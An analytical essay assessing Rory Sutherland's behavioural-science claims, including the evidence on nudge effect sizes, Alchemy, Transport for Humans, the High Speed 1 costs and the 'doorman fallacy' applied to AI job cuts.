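Independent research suggests how large an effect a client should expect. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges from academic journals with those tested by two "nudge units" in 126 randomised trials on 23 million people. One unit was inside the US government and the other worked with American public bodies. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average nudge in the journals raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 8.7 percentage points, or 33.4% relative to the control group. The average in the nudge units' trials was 1.4 points, or 8.0%.

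DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to small studies and publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and of researchers not to submit failures. The nudge units had opened their complete records, so nobody could have hidden a whole trial. But Maier and colleagues found suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the units had reported results selectively within trials, mainly by leaving out nudges that backfired. They also checked 32 of the federal unit's advance plans and found that 28 did not specify a sample size.

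Tripling a sales rate is a rise of 200%, about six times the average in the journals and 25 times the average in the nudge units. Such a rise is possible, since a terrible script leaves plenty of room for improvement and sales calls are different from government letters, but the claim needs much better evidence than a line in a biography. The Adobe figure, if it is proportional, is almost exactly what one would expect from the nudge units' trials, which makes it easier to believe.

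The larger academic argument concerns a 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, which pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). With an effect of that size, the average person who gets the nudge does better than about 67% of those who don't, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and cut the average to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, got -0.01 by another method. In the first paper, the corrected data favoured neither an effect nor the absence of one for nudges as a whole, so its title does not mean that nudges were shown to be ineffective. The evidence against an effect was strong for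 nudges that only provide information, but inconclusive for those that change the structure of a choice, such as its default option. Results also varied so much that some nudges could work well even if the average nudge did not.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) develops that last point. Both corrections assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so a mean near zero implies about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. The missing negative results may have gone unpublished, or they may never have existed. Without that assumption, the article estimates an average effect of 0.37 for the positive results alone, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This is useful evidence that some nudges work, but it is less useful to a client, who cannot know in advance whether a new nudge will be among the positive ones.

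The pooled studies are also a strange mixture. The largest effect, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when they received larger portions. Most finished the dish, so the amounts eaten varied little, which inflated the standardised effect. Measured by calories for the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averages of such different studies are meaningless, with or without a correction for bias.

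More data have not settled how well nudges work. A newer review combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports the review's average effect as 0.27, or 0.004 after a correction for the exaggerated results of small studies, though such corrections can go too far. The review could not reliably identify where nudges work best. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, concludes that nobody can yet distinguish effective nudges from chance results. But another synthesis of meta-analyses, listed in RePEc's *nep-nud New Economics Papers* (2025), found a small average effect of 0.063 that remained after correction, with strong evidence that it was above zero.

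Evidence for a single technique can also be biased. Behavioural scientists often tell people what most others do, and Britain's Behavioural Insights Team used this technique in tax letters that increased payments. But *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025), which pooled studies of such messages about health, found more positive results than expected among the less precise studies. That pattern often points to publication bias but does not prove it.

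### The case for cheap tests

Sutherland gave his answer to disappointing averages years before most of these studies appeared. He told Potter that a good marketer should keep running small, cheap experiments with a "low maximum downside and a potentially limitless upside". OgilvyOne's slogan for this was "dare to be trivial". In his foreword to the 2023 annual, he added that behavioural science sometimes works because its theories are correct, and sometimes because they "give you permission to test something different". On this view the average nudge hardly matters, because a company that tries ten ideas needs only one good one and can drop the rest.

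This is a good argument, and the wide variation between nudges supports it, but that variation is also a reason to test every time. If the effects in the synthesis that found 0.063 follow a bell curve, its estimate of their spread implies that about three in ten are below zero, so a company that skips the test will sometimes pay for a change that makes things worse. Sutherland also told Potter that some projects return 150 times their cost. That is quite possible when a change costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show how many other projects returned nothing.

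Cheap tests can pick false winners when they are small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a call centre tries ten new scripts on 100 calls each, and every script has the same true rate of 4 sales per 100. About two times in three, at least one script will make 7 or more sales by luck. The agency will then have an apparent winner, but the client will see the improvement disappear. The usual remedy is to test the winner again on new customers. The Adobe report recommends testing and replication but gives no result from a second test.

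A trial would also need roughly 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the nudge units' average gain of 1.4 percentage points on a control rate of about 17.5%. A shopping street in Woolwich cannot provide that many people, but a busy website or a national call centre can, and for them changing a sentence really is cheap.

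## Alchemy and Transport for Humans: the arguments and how they hold up

Sutherland made his fullest case for testing odd ideas in *Alchemy* (2019). The Irish Times' *Marketing and the science of ‘knowing what economists are wrong about’* quotes the line that sums up the book: "When you demand logic, you pay a hidden price: you destroy magic." He argues that people often act for reasons standard logic misses, so a company that considers only logical ideas will never find some of the best ones.

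Sutherland also explains why companies demand logic. In Penguin's *The 11 rules of succeeding with nonsensical ideas* (2019), he says people like logic that leads to a single right answer because nobody can fault them for following it. Lesh (2019), reviewing the book in *The Spectator*, connects this to evolution. People who could defend their actions to others were more likely to survive, so we mostly use reason to justify what we have already decided by instinct. If a manager cuts a price and loses money, people blame bad luck, but they think the manager foolish if the loss comes from raising it.

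Sutherland borrowed the book's main supporting ideas from economics and psychology. One is costly signalling, the idea that people trust a message more if it took money or effort that a cheat would not have been willing to spend. His example is the London taxi driver, who spends years memorising the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Satnav now does much of the same work, but Sutherland argues that the test still reassures passengers, because a driver who worked that hard for a licence is unlikely to risk it by cheating them. He may be right, though Uber's passengers seem content with a less demanding form of reassurance, the driver's rating.

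Another is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. Sutherland uses it to explain brands. Someone who pays extra for a well-known make of television may believe only that it is unlikely to be terrible, not that it is the best in the shop.

He also argues that changing how people perceive a product can work as well as changing the product. Uber's map, which shows the car approaching, doesn't shorten the wait, but he told Thought Economics that he thought the map was largely what made the company remarkable.

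Signalling and satisficing are not really irrational. A shopper who pays more to avoid a terrible television is sensible, and economists have had formal models of signalling since the 1970s. Much of *Alchemy* explains why behaviour that looks silly makes sense, although Penguin advertises the book as proof that people are not rational creatures. The claim about perception is more surprising, and researchers have tested a similar claim.

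### Watching the work

In its summary of the book, Penguin asks why countdown boards on platforms "take away the pain of train delays". The most relevant experiments are about websites. For *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton built an imitation of a popular travel site and asked 266 people to search it for the same trip. Some got their results at once. The rest waited 10 to 60 seconds and were randomly assigned to see either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a running list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

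People who had watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, but the list helped at every length.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed the work it was doing, most people preferred it to the instant one, 62% after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

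Buell and Norton think people value a service more when they can see the effort behind it, because they feel grateful for that effort. Their third experiment, with 143 people, supports this. Those who watched the search thought the site had tried harder and felt more grateful to it, but they were no less uncertain while they waited than people who saw only a progress bar.

That makes the research a poor test of countdown boards. A board shows passengers how long they will wait, and in these experiments both groups got that information from the progress bar. The 23% suggests that knowing the length of a wait is a weak substitute for not waiting. Knowing may still be much better than not knowing, but Buell and Norton did not test that. Uber's map fits the research better because it lets the passenger watch someone making an effort.

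The effort doesn't have to be great. In the fourth experiment, ratings did not differ significantly between a site that searched 3 other sites and one that searched 36. This is awkward for Sutherland's argument, because a costly signal is supposed to convince people by being hard to fake, and an animated list takes almost no effort to produce.

Showing the work can also backfire. In their last experiment, Buell and Norton invented a dating site and varied how attractive the match was. When the match was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated the site 2.47, while those who instantly got the same match rated it 3.24. A rail company that tells passengers how hard its engineers are working on a four-hour delay might get a similar reaction.

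The experiments used simulated searches that lasted a minute at most, the first had only about 20 people in each group, and the wait had no real consequences for participants. The results support Sutherland's general claim that a company can make a wait more acceptable without shortening it, but they don't show how well this works on a railway platform.

### Stories about winners

Few of the stories in *Alchemy* are supported by experiments like these. Penguin's summary also asks why Red Bull is so popular when "everyone hates the taste". Its success shows that a drink can sell well despite an unpleasant taste, but not that the taste helped, because the unpleasant drinks that failed have been forgotten and aren't counted.

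The most serious objection to the book is that a collection of odd ideas that worked doesn't show that odd ideas work more often than sensible ones. Suppose companies try 1,000 of each, and 20 of the odd ideas and 100 of the sensible ones succeed. An author could fill an entertaining book with those 20, even though the sensible ideas succeeded five times as often. The Rational Walk's *Alchemy by Rory Sutherland* agrees with Sutherland that human behaviour is too messy for economists' equations. That criticism of economists is fair, but it gives readers no way to tell which of Sutherland's own explanations are right.

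The story of Netflix that Sutherland told Thought Economics shows how easily such explanations go wrong. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, turned down a chance to buy Netflix for $50 million. Sutherland says Netflix was not worth that much at the time because it was only a postal version of Blockbuster, and that the "killer psychological hack", a monthly subscription with no late fees, came afterwards. But Netflix introduced subscriptions in 1999, the year before it offered to sell itself to Blockbuster. Dropping late fees also gave customers better terms, so those who liked the change were not responding only to psychology.

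His first rule for alchemists, that the opposite of a good idea can be another good idea, makes the problem worse. Ordinary economics can explain why a lower price increases sales, and if a higher price increases them instead, the explanation is that the price signalled quality. The rule helps people think of things to try, but it doesn't help them predict which will work.

Sutherland has a reasonable reply. He told Thought Economics that business should be more like a police investigation, in which detectives going door to door will listen to anything unusual, even if it would never stand up in court. Two officers caught Peter Sutcliffe, the Yorkshire Ripper, partly because one of them noticed that he had parked facing the wrong way. They went back later and found the weapons he had hidden. In business too, he said, "ultimately you will need evidence to support what you do". Cheap tests,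 which he favours and recommends to Ogilvy's clients, are a practical way to get that evidence.

The same case also shows how much damage a bad lead can do. Detectives spent more than a year looking for a man with a Wearside accent because of a hoax tape, while Sutcliffe lived in Bradford. By Sutherland's own standard, most of the stories in *Alchemy* are leads, but he often tells them as if they were proven.

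His better argument for following odd leads is that companies with similar data end up with similar ideas. An odd idea that works is worth more because competitors are less likely to have had it. That could justify testing odd ideas even if few succeed.

### Transport for Humans

Sutherland applied this thinking to travel in *Transport for Humans* (2021), which he wrote with Pete Dyson. According to the author note on AbeBooks, Dyson joined Ogilvy's behavioural science practice in 2013 and went on secondment to the Department for Transport in 2020 as its Principal Behavioural Scientist. He worked there on the response to Covid-19 and on sustainable travel, but wrote the book in a personal capacity. (In 2021 he also broke the record for cycling non-stop from Land's End to London, so he is hardly indifferent to speed.)

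In *Transport for Humans*, Dyson and Sutherland argue that engineers judge a journey by its speed and efficiency, while passengers also care about comfort, habit, status and variety. London Reconnections' *Nudging public transport*, a mostly admiring review, gives examples. Thameslink's latest trains came without seat-back tables, which saved a little money and a little time at stations but made the trains less useful to passengers. London Underground tried to reduce false alarms with notices telling passengers to use the alarm only in genuine emergencies, but the number of alarms rose. Dyson and Sutherland blame the bossy wording, although alarms were already rising and might have kept rising anyway.

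Some of the best suggestions save real time. Raising the speed of trains over junctions often costs less than raising their top speed. Dyson and Sutherland also want HS2, the high-speed line from London to Birmingham, to let passengers who arrive early take an unsold seat on an earlier train, as the Channel Tunnel's car shuttle already does. This would shorten door-to-door journeys without new track.

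Ableman says in *Pete Dyson on Transport for Humans* that Louise Haigh, who was transport secretary for part of 2024, borrowed the book from the House of Commons library and enjoyed it.

The transport planner Jarrett Walker enjoyed *Transport for Humans* too, but his Human Transit review, *Can We Just Make the Train Feel Faster?* (2022), contains the sharpest criticism. Dyson and Sutherland point out that a 32-minute train ride feels much like a 36-minute one, and ask whether operators could make the train feel faster instead. "The only bad word here is instead," Walker replies. Someone who gets to a low-paid job four minutes late is still late, however pleasant the ride was. He says Dyson and Sutherland risk "elite projection", fortunate people's habit of assuming that what suits them suits everyone, and offer little evidence against the importance of travel time.

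Walker's example is really about reliability. A worker can plan around a train that always takes 36 minutes, but not one that takes 32 on some days and 45 on others. Walker is right, though, that pleasant lighting won't help her if the train is late.

### The Eurostar example

The most famous example in this argument comes from Sutherland's first TED talk, which predates the book. He said that engineers asked to improve the train journey from London to Paris had spent £6 billion on new track to cut about 40 minutes from a three-and-a-half-hour journey. He suggested hiring the world's top supermodels to hand out free Château Pétrus instead. The railway would have £3 billion left, he said, and passengers would ask for slower trains. In a later talk, which the note-taking site Coconote transcribes, he suggested more seriously that spending one per cent of the money on good Wi-Fi would have done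 more for passengers than saving the 40 minutes.

Sutherland's figures are mostly right. The National Audit Office's *The completion and sale of High Speed 1* (2012) puts the cost of building the line at £6,163 million. Eurostar's fastest trains to Paris took about three hours before the first section opened in 2003, and about two and a quarter hours once the whole line opened in 2007. His figure of 40 minutes for the saving is therefore fair, but he overstated the original journey time by half an hour.

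The wine would be harder to afford. Passengers made 9.7 million Eurostar journeys in 2011, so £3 billion would cover about £310 a journey for one year, perhaps enough for a couple of glasses of Pétrus. Sutherland was joking, but serious proposals have the same difficulty, because an operator has to keep paying for good service while new track lasts for decades.

The audit office gives Sutherland some support on the better question of whether the line was worth the money. It estimated that the time savings would be worth £7.0 billion by 2070, against a net cost to taxpayers of £10.2 billion, and concluded that on those figures alone the line was not value for money. Even the £7.0 billion depends on all the time business travellers save becoming productive or cutting their employers' costs. Sutherland had mocked that idea in a 2010 column, writing that faster trains would only make clients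 in Newcastle start the meeting two hours earlier.

But the audit office mainly blamed bad forecasts. Between 2007 and 2011, Eurostar carried on average a third of the passengers that the line's builder had predicted in 1995. The line also did more than shorten the trip to Paris, which Sutherland left out when he said that the engineers had improved the journey "merely to make it shorter". Domestic passengers made 8.4 million journeys on it in 2011, and infrastructure faults delayed only 0.43% of services in 2010–11. The audit office also expected reduced crowding, better reliability and regeneration to have significant value, but lacked the data to estimate it. These benefits would need to be worth at least £8.3 billion for the project to return the £1.50 per pound that the government had promised in 1998.

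In the same 2010 column, he proposed spending £1 billion on the quality of rail travel instead of £15 billion on a high-speed line to the north. His list of things to fix included parking, ticket barriers, missing tables and overcrowding. Most of these are cheap to put right, but overcrowding on a busy line may need more trains and eventually more track.

### Putting a price on comfort

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose passengers make 10 million trips a year on a line, each lasting two hours and 20 minutes, and value their time at £12 an hour. Making the trip 20 minutes shorter is worth £4 a trip, or £40 million a year. If the railway instead keeps the same speed but makes two hours of the trip 20% less burdensome, that is worth a fifth of £24, or £4.80 a trip, which is £48 million a year. In this example, the added comfort is worth £8 million a year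 more than the time saved, and it may also cost much less to provide.

But the result depends heavily on the 20% figure. If the improvement is only 15%, it is worth £36 million, which is less than the gain from speed. Good Wi-Fi might make two hours much easier for a consultant with a laptop and do nothing for someone standing by the door. Sutherland's claim about Wi-Fi, which he offered only as his "contention", could be correct, but he would need to measure how passengers value it.

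Transport economists can also reply that they already do calculations like this. The Department for Transport's appraisal guidance (TAG) covers crowding and reliability as well as speed. It also asks planners to consider journey quality, including cleanliness, information and stress, though planners often describe these in words instead of putting a price on them. Behavioral Grooves' podcast page about the book, *Transport Your Thinking; Why We Need To Reframe Travel*, therefore goes too far in saying that the measures used to justify transport spending have nothing to do with what people care about.

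A narrower version of the complaint holds up. A minister who read the audit office's report would have found a figure of £7.0 billion for faster journeys but none for less crowded or more reliable ones, so speed could plausibly dominate the discussion.

### The doorman fallacy and AI

*Alchemy* describes a similar mistake in business, which Sutherland calls the doorman fallacy. A hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door, so it replaces him with an automatic door to save his wages. But he also recognised guests, deterred intruders and made the hotel look expensive, so without him it may have to charge less.

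He applied the same reasoning to AI in The Spectator's *AI will take jobs* (2025). Companies count every penny they save, he argues, but not the sales they lose. He says he has never understood why frontline staff always seem to lose their jobs first, and would rather AI replaced people in finance, compliance and HR. Lipnickas (2025), a marketing lecturer writing in *The Conversation*, used the fallacy to argue for pairing AI with human judgement. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had recently provided an example when it reversed a decision to replace 45 customer service staff with a voice bot.

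Sutherland doesn't oppose automation as such. In his Spectator column *The speed-camera approach to government* (2026), he called an AI analysis of public attitudes "remarkably insightful". In another column, he described riding in Waymo's driverless taxis in Miami and Austin, and wrote that after three minutes you give the car scarcely more attention than if a competent human were driving.

The doorman fallacy does not show how often a job's hidden value exceeds the saving from cutting it. *The Doorman Fallacy* (Petridis, 2026) says many firms that cut staff because of AI are now rehiring, but firms whose cuts worked would not be among them. A hotel chain could test this by removing the doormen from a random half of its hotels and comparing the two groups' profits a year later.
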